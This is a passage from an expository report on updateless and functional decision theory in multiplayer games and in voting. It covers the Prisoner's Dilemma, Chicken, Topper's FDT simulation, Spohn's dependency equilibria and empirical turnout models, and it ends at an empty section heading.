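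1. Each player compares all the combinations of policies that the players could follow between them, and picks the one with the highest expected utility. If they share a utility function, the same initial beliefs and a rule for breaking ties, they all pick the same combination.
2. A player who deviates alone produces some other combination from the same list. Its expected utility can't be higher, so the deviator gains nothing.

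The players only have to be rational enough to find the best combination, not copies of one another, and nobody has a reason to cheat. The result covers Dai's two-input game and a game in which an experimenter tells Alice and Bob, in separate rooms, which of two buttons to press. The instructions may differ. If both players obey, each wins $500. If only one obeys, each wins $100, and if neither does, they get nothing. Obeying is the best policy for both. Slepnev's proof-searching version of UDT1 can't find this policy, because the value of pressing button 1 depends on what the experimenter told the other player. UDT1.1 finds it by comparing whole policies.

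Even when players share a utility function, the best choice for one can depend on what the others do. Suppose Alice and Bob each win $100 if both press button 1, $200 if both press button 2, and nothing if they press different buttons. Both pressing button 2 is best, but both pressing button 1 is also an equilibrium. If Bob has settled on button 1, Alice gets nothing by pressing button 2. Slepnev first wrote that a UDT player need not assume that the others use UDT. When a commenter raised this kind of case, he agreed that it would be more accurate to call the assumption justified.

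The argument fails for the Prisoner's Dilemma at the second step. Mutual cooperation has the highest combined payoff, 14, but a player who defects alone gets 10 instead of 7. The result would apply if both players cared only about the combined payoff. Slepnev considers it a good sign that the result doesn't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating there requires detailed theorems about the other player to prevent cheating, and he had said for years that UDT was unusable in real life because it needed such theorems about other people's minds. He would leave the Prisoner's Dilemma to a theory of bargaining, which nobody has yet worked out to his satisfaction.

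### Why UDT has not been extended to games in general

Abram Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* that extending UDT to conflicts of interest will probably require new ideas, though other researchers had hoped UDT would eventually cover them. The difficulty is easiest to see in Chicken, where two drivers head straight for each other. Suppose each driver gets 6 if both swerve and 0 if they crash. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7.

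A UDT agent does well against an opponent who predicts what it will do and then responds. The agent adopts the policy of never swerving, the opponent predicts this and swerves, and the agent gets 7. But if two agents try this, they crash. In Demski's account, UDT always wants the option of moving first, so each agent tries to settle its policy before the other does, in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision." Each also wants to understand how the other's policy would respond to its own, and a whole policy is harder to choose than a single act, so each faces a more complicated decision with less time to think about it.

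Agents usually find an equilibrium by learning what others do through real or imagined repeated play, but UDT chooses its policy before taking any such experience into account. Even learning would not be enough for cooperation, because it often leads to a correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator could privately recommend a move to each player and neither would gain by disobeying. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Players who realize that they are in a repeated game can sustain cooperation, but they can also get stuck in many worse outcomes. Demski compares even FairBot's success to that of a player in a repeated game who cooperates until the other defects, and then never cooperates again.

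Demski's last difficulty is that two unrelated agents have no reason to start from the same beliefs. A UDT agent coordinates with its copies by reasoning from beliefs it held before observing anything, and its copies share those beliefs. People's beliefs agree as far as they do mostly because people have learned from the same world, and UDT sets that learning aside. Demski still thinks agents should choose policies without updating on ordinary observations, but is much less sure that they should do the same with mathematical facts, including facts about what another agent's algorithm will do.

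There may be no best theory for all games. Suppose a rock sits on the accelerator of the other car in Chicken, so that the car can't swerve. Any sensible driver swerves and gets 2, while the rock's payoff is 7. Two drivers who follow the same sensible theory can't both get 7, because a driver gets 7 only when the other swerves alone. So the rock's payoff against followers of the theory is higher than their payoff against one another. A commenter on Demski's post adds that a driver should distinguish a rock from a clever opponent who has deliberately become as stubborn as one, because a policy of crashing into such opponents could deter people from trying this but can't deter a rock.

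### A few defectors among many UDT agents

The same problem arises in the Prisoner's Dilemma when players can't recognize one another. Suppose a large population meets in random pairs to play a single round, and nobody can tell what kind of opponent they have. A share q of the players run UDT and cooperate, and the rest always defect, as CDT agents do. The average payoffs are:

- UDT agent: 7q + 1(1 − q) = 1 + 6q
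- defector: 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q

If 99% of the players run UDT, they get 6.94 each and the defectors get 9.94. The UDT agents are still right to cooperate, because if their common algorithm returned "defect", every player would defect and get 4. Cooperating is better for them as long as q is above 1/2, the threshold found earlier.

Proponents of FDT often defend it on the grounds that its agents end up with more. Topper, for instance, would adopt whichever theory best maximizes utility instead of arguing over which makes the most metaphysical sense. Here, as with the twins, the result of that test depends on the comparison. A defector does better than a UDT agent in the same population. A single UDT agent who switched to defecting while everyone else stayed the same would gain 3, but if all the UDT agents switched, each would lose 2.94. CDT evaluates the choice by the effect of the single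 switch and UDT by the effect of the joint one, so each theory does better by its own standard.

One response is that the defectors benefit from being few. Suppose the remaining 1% also run UDT, but a version whose output does not depend on the output of the majority's algorithm. Only 1% of their opponents share their algorithm, so they defect too and also get 9.94. This is correct, but CDT agents can still profit from a UDT majority in a way that UDT agents cannot profit from a CDT majority. If 99% of the players follow CDT and 1% follow UDT, everybody defects and gets 4.

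This matters if successful players become more common. The average payoff across the whole population is 4 + 3q, which starts at 6.97 and falls as the defectors multiply. When q gets down to 1/2, the UDT agents are earning only 4 and have nothing left to lose by defecting. Below that point they defect, and everyone gets 4. (UDT agents who cared about their future numbers might defect earlier to keep the defectors from spreading, but then the payoffs would not contain everything they care about.)

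Topper recommends teaching people FDT because everyone seems better off the more people follow it. This is true with these payoffs, since both formulas rise with q. But a defector gains just as much from each new convert, so they have the same reason to recommend FDT even though they don't follow it.

### A simulation with imperfect signals

Topper's 2020 simulation gives players some ability to recognize one another. It starts with 10,000 agents, divided equally into FDT agents, defectors (representing CDT agents) and unconditional cooperators, and uses the same payoffs as this report. Before each game, an agent receives a signal about its opponent's type, which is right 90% of the time and indicates each of the two wrong types 5% of the time. The agents play 100 games per generation against random opponents. Then 1% of them reproduce and 1% die, with high earners more likely to reproduce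 and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% mutate into a random type.

Topper's FDT agents treat their response to each signal as a separate output. In the first generation, an agent that receives the signal "FDT" faces another FDT agent with probability 0.9, and such an opponent has also received the signal "FDT" with probability 0.9. The two are sure to make the same move only if both are FDT agents that received this signal. Cooperating is worth 6.16 and defecting 4.30, so the agent cooperates. It defects on the other two signals.

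In the first generation, FDT agents averaged 6.8, defectors 6.1 and cooperators 3.1. The FDT agents' advantage came from meeting one another, which earned each of them 6.7, while a defector who met an FDT agent got only 4.3. FDT went on to dominate the population, and also did well in six runs with randomly chosen payoffs. In another run, where most agents were defectors at first, it took longer to win. That win depended on mutation, which kept adding agents of the rarer types. Without mutation, defectors continued to outnumber FDT agents by about nine to one.

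With weaker signals, 60% accurate or worse, the FDT agents always defected and spread no faster than the defectors. At about 65% accuracy, they eventually took over. The result changes there because an FDT agent does better by cooperating only if the chance that its opponent both runs FDT and has received the signal "FDT" is more than 1/2. Once the unconditional cooperators have died out and the other two types are about equally common, that chance is 0.45 with 60% accuracy and 0.51 with 65%.

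Topper concludes that "FDT can only ever do better than CDT, never worse," which is true within this model. The FDT agents cooperate only on a signal that defectors seldom send, and whenever the signal is good enough to make cooperation worthwhile, defectors also earn less than FDT agents. But the result depends on a feature that Topper calls peculiar. Even when the whole population runs FDT, an agent that receives a wrong signal defects, although it is certain that its opponent runs FDT too. Topper would prefer agents with the same beliefs to act alike, whatever signals they had received.

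Suppose we improve the agents by letting them choose a single policy covering all three signals, as UDT1.1 would. Let 99% of the population be FDT agents and 1% defectors, with signals still 90% accurate. Because FDT agents are so common, even an opponent who triggers the signal "defector" has about an 85% chance of being an FDT agent.

| Policy of the FDT agents | FDT agents' average | Defectors' average |
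|---|---|---|
| Cooperate on every signal | 6.94 | 9.94 |
| Defect only on the signal "defector" | 6.82 | 4.59 |
| Cooperate only on the signal "FDT" | 6.67 | 4.30 |

The first policy is best for the FDT agents, but it is also the only one under which the defectors do better than the FDT agents. Each FDT agent would have to give up 0.12 in payoff to keep the defectors' payoffs down. So improving the agents makes Topper's claim false, even though the signals are as accurate as before. If payoffs determine who reproduces, the defectors then multiply until they make up about 5% of the population. At that point, acting on the signal "defector" becomes worthwhile, and the defectors lose their advantage. Recognition therefore limits the damage but does not eliminate the defectors.

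Topper also ran a game in which each player guesses a number from 0 to 100 and tries to come closest to two-thirds of the average guess. In the first generation, CDT agents guessed 23.68, while FDT agents guessed 21.05, which was exactly right. The CDT agents erred because they left other CDT agents out of their forecast of the average. CDT does not require this omission, since an agent that can't influence its copies' guesses can still predict them. Topper acknowledges that his CDT agents are rather shallow in this game.

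### Two designers and a hidden exception

People who build agents can choose which decision theory to give them. In the discussion under *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagines that Omega asks two people to each design an AI. The AIs first face problems such as Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging individually, then play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each other with their source code hidden. Each designer's utility is their own AI's total score.

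Because the code is hidden, nothing one designer writes can affect the other AI's move. If the code were open, even a causal designer would have a reason to submit something like FairBot. Dai thought it rational for people to defect in a one-shot dilemma, and concluded that each designer should want an AI that defects. But under the theory being discussed, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of FDT, two agents who know of each other cooperate. A designer would therefore have to add an exception to TDT for this one game, and Dai was reluctant to accept a theory that needed exceptions.

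Dai sketched an "exceptionless" algorithm to avoid them. The AI works out what its creator, given unlimited time, would have written in a complete table of outputs, and then returns the entry for its current input. An AI with a causal designer would take one box in Newcomb's problem, because a predictor who examines the AI later will respond to what is in the table. It would defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because the other AI can't respond to the table. It would pay Omega in counterfactual mugging only if Omega made its prediction after the designer wrote the code. Dai argued that such an AI could do no worse than a TDT agent in the same world if others couldn't tell them apart, but that a world full of such AIs would do worse than a world full of TDT agents.

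Yudkowsky replied that Dai was contradicting himself by applying one argument to both designers and then treating their decisions as logically independent. The decisions are physically independent, but they are logically dependent if the same reasoning leads both designers to defect. Yudkowsky also denied that TDT agents cooperate with every other TDT agent. A TDT agent estimates how much more likely the other AI is to cooperate if the agent does, allowing for the chance that the other designer has secretly added an exception. If that chance is high enough, the agent defects without needing an exception of its own.

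This answers the complaint about exceptions but doesn't establish whether the AIs will cooperate. That depends on how closely the designers' decisions are linked, and Dai and Yudkowsky judged this from different impressions of people. Dai came to accept that two human players might cooperate, though he still thought it unlikely.

Dai also argued that the case for cooperation has an absurd consequence. In the example, everyone cooperates except one man, whose brain lesion makes him defect but doesn't affect his skill at building AIs. He, or his AI, exploits everybody else and could take over the world. Another participant answered that the man was just lucky. Someone who deliberately gave themselves such a lesion would be deciding to defect, and others who reasoned the same way would also defect. One lucky defector also gives the others little reason to change. In a group of 100 in which everyone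 plays everyone else, the 99 cooperators still average 6.94. This answer works if the players care only about their own scores. If a higher score lets one AI take over, as in Dai's example, the players also care about relative scores and are no longer playing the same game.

### Dependency equilibria

Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, takes a different approach, which replaces the usual definition of an equilibrium and doesn't mention algorithms. It starts with a joint probability distribution p over the players' moves. In a Nash equilibrium the moves are independent, so a player's beliefs about the other are the same whichever move the player considers. Spohn drops this requirement and has each player use the probability of the other's move b given the player's own move a. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if, for every move a that has positive probability and every alternative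 a′,

Σ_b p(b | a) u(a, b) ≥ Σ_b p(b | a′) u(a′, b),

and the same holds for the other player. Correlated equilibria also allow the moves to depend on each other, but there a player who considers disobeying the mediator keeps the same beliefs about what the other will do. Spohn's players change those beliefs along with the move.

The Prisoner's Dilemma has a whole family of symmetric dependency equilibria. If x is the probability that each player cooperates, the joint probabilities are:

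| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | x(1 + x)/2 | x(1 − x)/2 |
| **Player defects** | x(1 − x)/2 | (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 |

A player who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability (1 + x)/2, and a player who defects expects it with probability x/2. The difference between these probabilities is always 1/2, the break-even point for these payoffs, so both moves have an expected payoff of 4 + 3x. At x = 0, the result is ordinary mutual defection, and each player gets 4. At x = 1/2, the players make the same move three times in four, and each expects 5.5. At x = 1, both cooperate and get 7.

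In the last case, a player who is certain to cooperate has no defined beliefs about the other player's move given that she herself defects. Spohn therefore treats certainty as the limit of a series of distributions in which every move has some chance. For example, suppose the players both cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Cooperating is then worth 7 and defecting 4, however small ε is, and mutual cooperation is the limit as ε shrinks to zero.

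By the same method, Spohn proves that any pair of moves is a dependency equilibrium if it is at least as good for both players as some Nash equilibrium. A player who considers deviating from the pair expects to end up in that Nash equilibrium. The players don't need equal payoffs or identical programs. If mutual cooperation is worth 7 to one player and 8 to the other, it is still a dependency equilibrium, although Slepnev's proof-searching agents may fail to cooperate in that case. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) extends the definition and this result to Bayesian games, in which players may be unsure what the others want. It covers cooperation between agents who reason alike but may have very different aims.

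Spohn notes that arguments like Hofstadter's do not rule out mutual defection and are hard to apply when the players' positions differ. He aims instead to derive cooperation from a general account of rationality. The derivation is valid, but it starts from what each player believes the other would do given each of their own moves. If those beliefs are set at x = 0, both players should defect under the same rule.

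Spohn acknowledges that the idea can look like "causal nonsense", as if each move influenced the other, but answers that the moves may have a common cause. *Dependency Equilibria*, a later and fuller paper by Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, gives the example of two prisoners with a long criminal career together. They have had time to develop linked expectations, and need not give them up when the police separate them. Their shared history explains how their moves could be correlated, but a causal theorist can accept the correlation and still defect, for the same reason that a CDT agent smokes in the smoking lesion case. A prisoner who already knows their own state of mind may also learn little about the partner from making the final choice.

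The definition also allows strange outcomes. In one equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, three results are equally likely: both cooperate, only the second player cooperates, or both defect. The first player expects 7 and the second only 4, yet neither expects more from one move than from the other. In the game Hi-Lo, the players get 2 each if both choose "high", 1 each if both choose "low", and nothing if they differ. In one dependency equilibrium they always differ, because each believes that the other will do the opposite of whatever they do. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player can expect less than they could secure alone, which is 4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0 in Hi-Lo. They leave open how players should choose among the equilibria, and say that this problem looks even more pressing than for Nash equilibria.

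One way to narrow the choice is to restrict who can depend on whom. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) does this with a graph of the players, which gives equilibria between Nash's and Spohn's. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) connects Spohn's definition to a theory of learning agents that are part of the world they predict, and recovers his equilibria by giving those agents a shared correlation device.

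The population with 99% UDT agents shows how much depends on such restrictions. If the UDT agents' moves depend on one another and the defectors' moves depend on nobody's, both types maximize conditional expected payoff. A UDT agent expects 6.94 from cooperating and 4 from defecting, while a defector expects 6.94 from cooperating and 9.94 from defecting. The two types face the same opponents, but they differ in which other moves they believe would change along with their own.

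## Voting as the policy of a group

Someone deciding whether to vote can consider the effect of one more vote, or the effect of everyone voting whose decision depends on the same reasoning. Proponents of FDT think voters should consider the second, and that voting is often rational as a result. They have made this argument several times, but with almost no calculations.

### What the proponents say

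Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT agents "form successful voting coalitions in elections". In their example, ten agents each decide whether to pay $1,000 to enter a voting booth, and each receives $1,000,000 if and only if all ten vote. They say that ten CDT agents who know that the others are also CDT agents will stay at home, unless they are already convinced that the others will vote. An FDT agent regards the ten decisions as linked, compares gaining $999,000 with gaining nothing, and votes.

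This example is easier for CDT than Yudkowsky and Soares suggest. A vote is pivotal if the other nine all vote, so a CDT agent should vote if it thinks the chance of that is above 1 in 1,000. If the others decide independently, a 47% chance of each one voting is enough. The ten agents have a coordination problem in which everyone voting and nobody voting are both stable, and FDT selects the better outcome. In most large elections, though, a single vote would be very unlikely to matter even if every like-minded person voted.

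Topper briefly discusses real elections at the end of his paper. A common reply to the sceptic is that if everyone thought that way, nobody would vote, and Topper says FDT supports this reply. When an FDT agent imagines staying at home, it imagines other voters staying at home too, and the more similar they are to the agent, the more likely they are to do so. Abstaining then hurts the voter's own side most, provided that people who reason like the voter also share the voter's politics. Topper does not estimate how many people would shift or by how much.

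Yudkowsky states the general rule, which we can call the cohort principle. A cohort is the set of voters whose choices depend logically on the same decision. A voter should treat that decision as settling whether the whole cohort votes, and should weigh the total burden on its members against the consequences of their voting. Yudkowsky accepts that voting may still be irrational if the election is unlikely to be close, the candidates hardly differ, or the cohort is too small to matter.

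### A cohort of 1,000

An invented election shows what the principle implies. A cohort has 1,000 members who all support the same candidate, and voting costs each of them c. Without the cohort's votes, the other side's lead is normally distributed with a mean of 600 and a standard deviation of 1,000. If n members vote, their side wins when that lead is smaller than n, which has probability

P(n) = Φ((n − 600)/1,000).

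Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed quantity is less than z standard deviations above its mean. If no member votes, the chance of winning is 0.274. One vote raises it by about 0.00033, and all 1,000 votes raise it by about 0.38, to 0.655.

Suppose each member cares only about their own benefit b from winning and their own cost c of voting, and that b is 1,000c. If voting takes $10 worth of time, winning is worth $10,000 to each member. The usual formula compares c with b times the chance of being pivotal. That product is 0.33c, so the member stays at home. Under the cohort principle, the member compares c with a gain of 381c, and votes.

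This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with 1,000 players. However many others vote, one more vote never raises the chance of winning by more than 0.0004, so it is worth at most 0.4c to the person who casts it. Staying at home is therefore strictly dominant. But the vote is also worth at least 0.33c to every other member, or more than 330c to the whole cohort. Each member can expect 274c if nobody votes and 654c, after subtracting the cost of voting, if everybody does. Anyone who would defect against a twin has the same reason to stay at home here, and anyone who would cooperate with one has the same reason to vote, if the other 999 decisions depend on theirs.

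The cohort can be much smaller than 1,000. If b is 1,000c, four members are enough, because four votes raise the chance of winning by more than 1 in 1,000. If b is 100c, the cohort needs about 30 members, and if b is 10c, it needs about 280. With all 1,000 members, voting is worthwhile for anyone who values winning at more than 2.6c.

Yudkowsky presents the causal view as implying that nobody has any responsibility for an election decided by three votes, and asks where the result could then have come from. The example suggests how a causal theorist could answer. Before the election, each vote has a small chance of being decisive. Adding the cohort's votes one at a time gives 1,000 small increases in the chance of winning, which add up to 0.38. CDT therefore gives each vote a small share of the effect. It only rules out a voter counting the effect of all 1,000 votes when deciding whether to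 cast one.

### Counting everyone's benefits and costs

Yudkowsky's wording leaves open whose benefits the cohort should consider. Suppose the members are public-spirited, so each wants to maximize the total benefit B of the better result to the whole population, counted once, minus the cohort's total voting costs. The cohort principle then makes much less difference.

| What each member counts | One vote is worthwhile if the rest stay at home | The whole cohort's voting is worthwhile |
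|---|---|---|
| Own benefit b and own cost | b above about 3,000c | b above about 2.6c |
| Everyone's benefit B and the cohort's costs | B above about 3,000c | B above about 2,620c |

The two methods disagree about public-spirited voters only if B is between about 2,620c and 3,000c. Above that range, a single vote is worth casting whatever the other members do. Below it, voting would not be worthwhile even if the whole cohort did it. A self-interested member ignores the benefit to other people, which is almost all the good their vote does, and the cohort principle brings that benefit back into the calculation. A public-spirited member has already counted it, so reasoning about 1,000 votes multiplies the costs by 1,000 and the benefits by only slightly more.

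The benefits rise slightly faster because the cohort's side is behind, so each vote its members cast narrows the gap and makes the next vote more likely to be decisive. At B = 2,800c, for example, one vote is worth 0.93c if the other members stay at home and 1.03c if they all vote. Public-spirited members should therefore do what they expect the rest to do. Since they share a utility function, all they need in order to vote is confidence that the others will. Even an ordinary causal voter with that confidence will vote.

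The range hardly matters in practice. If c is $10, a B of 3,000c is $30,000, or 30 cents per person in an electorate of 100,000. Any result that matters to the public is worth more than that, so public-spirited voters in this example already have the causal reason to vote that Barnett describes.

### When only part of the cohort should vote

Randomizing did not help the twins in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can help here because votes beyond the winning threshold are wasted. Keep the same election and self-interested members with b at 1,000c, but let the cohort have 10,000 members. If each votes with probability m, about 10,000m of them turn out. (The actual number will vary by about 50, which is negligible compared with the uncertainty about the lead.) Each member's expected payoff is then

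1,000c × Φ((10,000m − 600)/1,000) − mc.

This is highest when m is about 0.47. At that value, around 4,670 people vote, and their side's chance of losing is about 1 in 43,000. Raising m further would burden the members more than reducing the remaining risk would benefit them. In a cohort of fewer than about 4,500 people, everyone should vote.

The best policy for the larger cohort is therefore for each member to decide by a separate lottery whether to vote. It beats universal voting by about 0.5c per member. That gain is small compared with the benefit of winning, but the policy saves more than 5,000 people a trip to the polls. An agent following the cohort principle as Yudkowsky states it would miss this policy, because it would compare only "we all vote" with "we all stay at home".

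### When the other side has a cohort too

So far the other side's supporters have not responded to the cohort's policy. Now they also have a cohort of 1,000, with the same stakes and costs, and the expected lead among everyone else is still 600 votes. The table gives the expected payoff, in multiples of c, to each member of the trailing cohort and then to each member of the leading one.

| | Leading cohort stays at home | Leading cohort votes |
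|---|---|---|
| **Trailing cohort stays at home** | 274, 726 | 55, 944 |
| **Trailing cohort votes** | 654, 345 | 273, 725 |

Each cohort does better by voting, whatever the other does. But if both vote, the extra votes cancel out, so everyone loses c and the chances are the same as if both had stayed home. The two cohorts are therefore in a Prisoner's Dilemma with each other, where staying home is cooperating and voting is defecting. Each cohort is able to defect against the other because its members cooperate among themselves.

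The lottery also stops being the best policy when the other side has a cohort that can respond. If the trailing side has a cohort of 10,000 and sends about 4,670 voters, a leading cohort of the same size should respond by sending about 8,140. The trailing cohort's best response is then to send everyone, and the leading cohort's best response to that is to send everyone too. All 20,000 people end up voting, and the trailing side's chance of winning is again 0.274.

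### Voting rules as a duty

Economists studied this kind of problem well before UDT or FDT. In 1980, John Harsanyi proposed treating voters as rule utilitarians, who follow the rule that would produce the greatest total utility if everyone followed it. In his example, a beneficial policy needs a fixed number of votes to pass, and voting is equally burdensome for everyone. The best rule is to vote with a probability between zero and one, for the same reason as in the cohort of 10,000.

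Coate and Conlin's *A Group Rule–Utilitarian Approach to Voter Turnout* (2004) and Feddersen and Sandroni's *A Theory of Participation in Elections* (2006) later developed this idea into theories of turnout. In a 2002 version of their paper, Feddersen and Sandroni explain why Harsanyi's account needed changing. If everybody agrees which candidate is better, nobody votes for the other one, so a single vote is enough to win and rule utilitarians would hardly vote at all. Large turnout requires disagreement. Both papers divide voters into two groups, and each group follows the rule it considers best, given the other group's rule.

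They also replace Harsanyi's lottery with a cost limit, so that people vote only if their cost is below it. This produces the same number of votes at a lower total cost. If costs in the cohort of 10,000 are spread evenly between 0 and 2c, the best limit still brings out about 47% of the members, but the average cost per member falls from 0.47c to 0.22c because the members who vote are those with the lowest costs. Yudkowsky briefly considers a shared limit of this kind, with some individual variation around it, but doubts that one could identify it in the way large numbers of people actually decide.

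A rule in these models is a function from a voter's cost to an act, which makes it a policy in the sense used by UDT. Coate and Conlin's voters also rank rules the way UDT ranks policies, by the payoff they would expect before learning their own costs. A self-interested voter who learned that voting would cost 0.9c before ranking the rules would prefer one that made an exception for people with that cost. The copies in the red and blue rooms had the same problem. UDT avoids it by not updating, and the turnout models avoid it by assuming that people feel a duty to follow the rule.

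In Feddersen and Sandroni's model, some people, called ethical agents, receive a payoff D for doing their duty, which is to follow their group's best rule. The rest receive nothing for it and abstain. In Riker and Ordeshook's older theory, people get satisfaction only from voting, but here an ethical agent whose voting cost is above the rule's limit gets D for staying at home. The population is so large that no single vote has any effect, so D is the only motive for following the rule, and an ethical CDT agent will follow it whenever D exceeds the cost. FDT can recommend the same policy without this payoff, because it takes into account the logical dependence between the voters' decisions.

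When ethical agents compare rules, they consider who will comply. Suppose a group could win only if its abstainers voted too. The rule "everyone votes" would then be a bad one, because the abstainers would ignore it and the group would lose after its ethical members had gone to the trouble of voting. The best rule would be for everyone to stay at home. Someone applying the cohort principle should likewise count only people whose decisions would change.

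### What the models predict

Feddersen and Sandroni solve an example in which nobody knows what share of each group is ethical, and every share from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The table applies their formulas to groups of different sizes, with costs set so that 35% of people vote when the population is evenly divided.

| Minority's share of the population | Minority turnout | Majority turnout | Overall turnout | Majority's chance of winning |
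|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| 20% | 40% | 20% | 24% | 75% |
| 1% | 50% | 7% | 7% | 96% |

Members of the minority vote at a higher rate, because getting a given fraction of a small group to vote takes less total effort. The majority still usually wins. Turnout falls as more of the population agrees, since a large majority can win with only a few of its members voting. Turnout also rises with the importance of the election. A fixed sense of duty to vote would produce none of these patterns, because the same people would vote whatever was at stake.

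Feddersen and Sandroni (2005), in *The Calculus of Ethical Voting*, found that the first two results hold more generally. But turnout does not always fall as the expected margin of victory grows. Even in the simple example, making the election more important raises both turnout and the expected margin. Data on whether close elections have high turnout would therefore be weak evidence for or against the theory.

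Sometimes neither group has a best rule to settle on. If both groups knew exactly how many votes each rule would produce, a group that was losing narrowly would send a few more voters, and a group that was winning comfortably would send fewer. A group could not make its turnout unpredictable by having each member toss a coin, because thousands of separate tosses average out. The members would need a shared random signal that the other side could not see. Uncertainty about how many people will comply, or how many support each side, can remove the problem by making the chance of winning change gradually with turnout. The cohort principle has the same problem when two cohorts oppose each other, and gives no rule for resolving it.

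### Evidence from Texas

Coate and Conlin tested their model on 363 local referenda in Texas between 1976 and 1996. In each, a community that banned the retail sale of alcohol voted on whether to relax the ban. There was usually no other election on the same day, so liquor was the only issue that could bring people to the polls. Turnout averaged 36%, but it was below 10% in some places and above 75% in others.

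*Voter Turnout* (2002), an earlier version of the paper, describes the model in detail. Each supporter gains b if the measure passes, and each opponent loses x. Nobody knows exactly what share of the community supports the measure. Each side chooses the cost limit that maximizes its members' average payoff, given the other side's limit. In equilibrium, the ratio of the two sides' turnout rates is the square root of the ratio of their stakes, so a side whose members have four times as much at stake votes at twice the rate.

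Coate and Conlin estimated the stakes, the costs of voting and the expected level of support from features of each community and referendum, such as the share of Baptists, the kind of alcohol sales proposed and whether the vote fell on a weekend. The fitted model accounted for 54% of the variation in turnout in favour and 49% of the variation in turnout against. In the model, supporters were a slight majority on average, but opponents cared more and voted at a higher rate, 42% compared with 31%.

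If the average cost of voting was $15, the estimated value of winning was about $7 to a supporter and $11 to an opponent. The average cost limits were higher, at about $9 and $12. In the model, some people therefore spend more on voting than they would personally gain even if their vote were certain to decide the result. A group can have reason to set limits this high, because each vote benefits all its members. But a self-interested voter who already knows that voting will cost them more than winning is worth to them can't justify voting by imagining any number of other people voting too. To justify it, they would have to choose a limit as if they did not yet know their own cost.

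The estimates also show how wasteful it can be when two groups each follow their own best rule. Of the 363 proposals, 110 would have brought the community a net benefit before counting voting costs, but only 39 referenda were worth holding once those costs were included.

Coate and Conlin compared their model with two alternatives. In one, people vote to express themselves, as fans cheer at a football match, and the more they care, the more willing they are to vote. In the other, people seek the approval of those who agree with them, so they are more willing to vote when their side is popular. A statistical test favoured the group model over both at the 5% level. But Coate and Conlin describe the two alternatives as ad hoc, so beating them is a fairly modest achievement.

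Purely causal reasoning by voters is a more important rival explanation, particularly since these communities had only about 4,400 adults on average and a vote is more likely to be decisive in a small electorate. *The Performance of the Pivotal-Voter Model in Small-Scale Elections* (Coate, Conlin and Moro, 2008) used the Texas referenda to test a model in which people vote only for the chance of deciding the result. The model predicted turnout fairly well, but it predicted closer results than occurred. A simple model of expressive voting did better. This counts against the idea that people vote only because they might be pivotal, but it does not show that they think of themselves as choosing for a group.

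Coate and Conlin acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether voters follow a group rule on their own initiative or groups organize their members and get the right ones to the polls. They also leave open why citizens would follow such a rule. Logical dependence is one possible answer, but a sense of duty, loyalty to one's side or a well-run campaign could produce the same turnout figures.

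### Voters who care to different degrees

Both models assume that everyone in a group has the same stake. Grillo (2020) argues that this assumption hides a weakness. If members' stakes differ, a rule that maximizes the group's total utility ignores those differences when determining who votes. A vote helps the group equally whoever casts it, so the rule has the members with the lowest voting costs vote, however little they care about the outcome. In real elections, though, people who care more are more likely to vote.

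In Grillo's alternative, each voter maximizes their own utility, assuming that others will act on the same principle. It predicts higher turnout among people who care more. This is closer to FDT than rule utilitarianism is, because voters still pursue their own goals and only the imagined behaviour of others changes. Feddersen and Sandroni describe John Roemer's related idea of a Kantian equilibrium, in which people contribute to a political party. Each person gives an amount such that they would not want everyone's contribution to rise or fall. The lottery in the cohort of 10,000 has this property, since at a voting probability of 0.47 no member would want everyone's probability to be slightly higher or lower.

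Such a voter still has to decide whose behaviour to imagine changing. Alger, Dierks and Laslier (2025), in *Does universalization ethics justify participation in large elections?*, analyse voters who ask what would happen if others behaved as they do, and distinguish those who consider only their own party's supporters from those who consider everyone. This choice can change whether a person should vote. In the election with two cohorts of 1,000, a member who imagines only their own cohort acting as they do should vote, but one who imagines both cohorts doing so should stay at home, because the extra votes would cancel out.

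## Which voters decide together

The cohort of 1,000 was an assumption, and the case for voting depends heavily on its size. *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* is a conversation between staff of the funder Open Philanthropy and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In it, the philosopher Nick Beckstead asks how one could estimate, even in principle, how many more votes a candidate gets when one supporter decides to vote. The standard answer is one, and anyone who gives a larger number needs a way to tell whose votes to count. Yudkowsky grants that proponents are still debating this and lists several ways cohorts might work.

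### What the members have in common

People can have similar reasons for turning out but different reasons for choosing a candidate. Yudkowsky suggests that these may be two decisions, with a large cohort deciding together whether to vote and a smaller one deciding together whom to vote for. Suppose 1,000 people use the same reasoning to decide whether to vote. If they all favour one candidate and turn out, they add 1,000 votes to that candidate's margin. If 550 favour that candidate and the rest favour the opponent, they add 100, and if they are evenly split, they add nothing.

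The choice of candidate can matter even then. If 200 people choose on the same basis and would vote anyway, a change in their reasoning that switches their votes moves the margin by 400, because each switch takes one vote from one side and adds one to the other. So an hour spent studying the candidates might be worthwhile for someone whose decision to turn out makes no difference.

If people share a limit on the cost they will accept, as Yudkowsky suggests they might, the number of linked votes is much smaller than the number of people who share the limit. Suppose 1,000 supporters have costs spread evenly between $0 and $20, and each votes if their cost is below a common limit, which is equally likely to be anywhere from $8 to $12. A supporter with a cost of $10 votes only if the limit is above $10, in which case it averages $11 and an average of 550 people vote. If this supporter stays at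 home, the limit averages $9 and an average of 450 people vote. Average turnout is therefore 100 votes higher when this supporter votes, even though all 1,000 share the limit. A supporter with a cost of $2 votes under every limit in the range, so their decision is not linked to any difference in turnout.

### Voters who have heard of the theory

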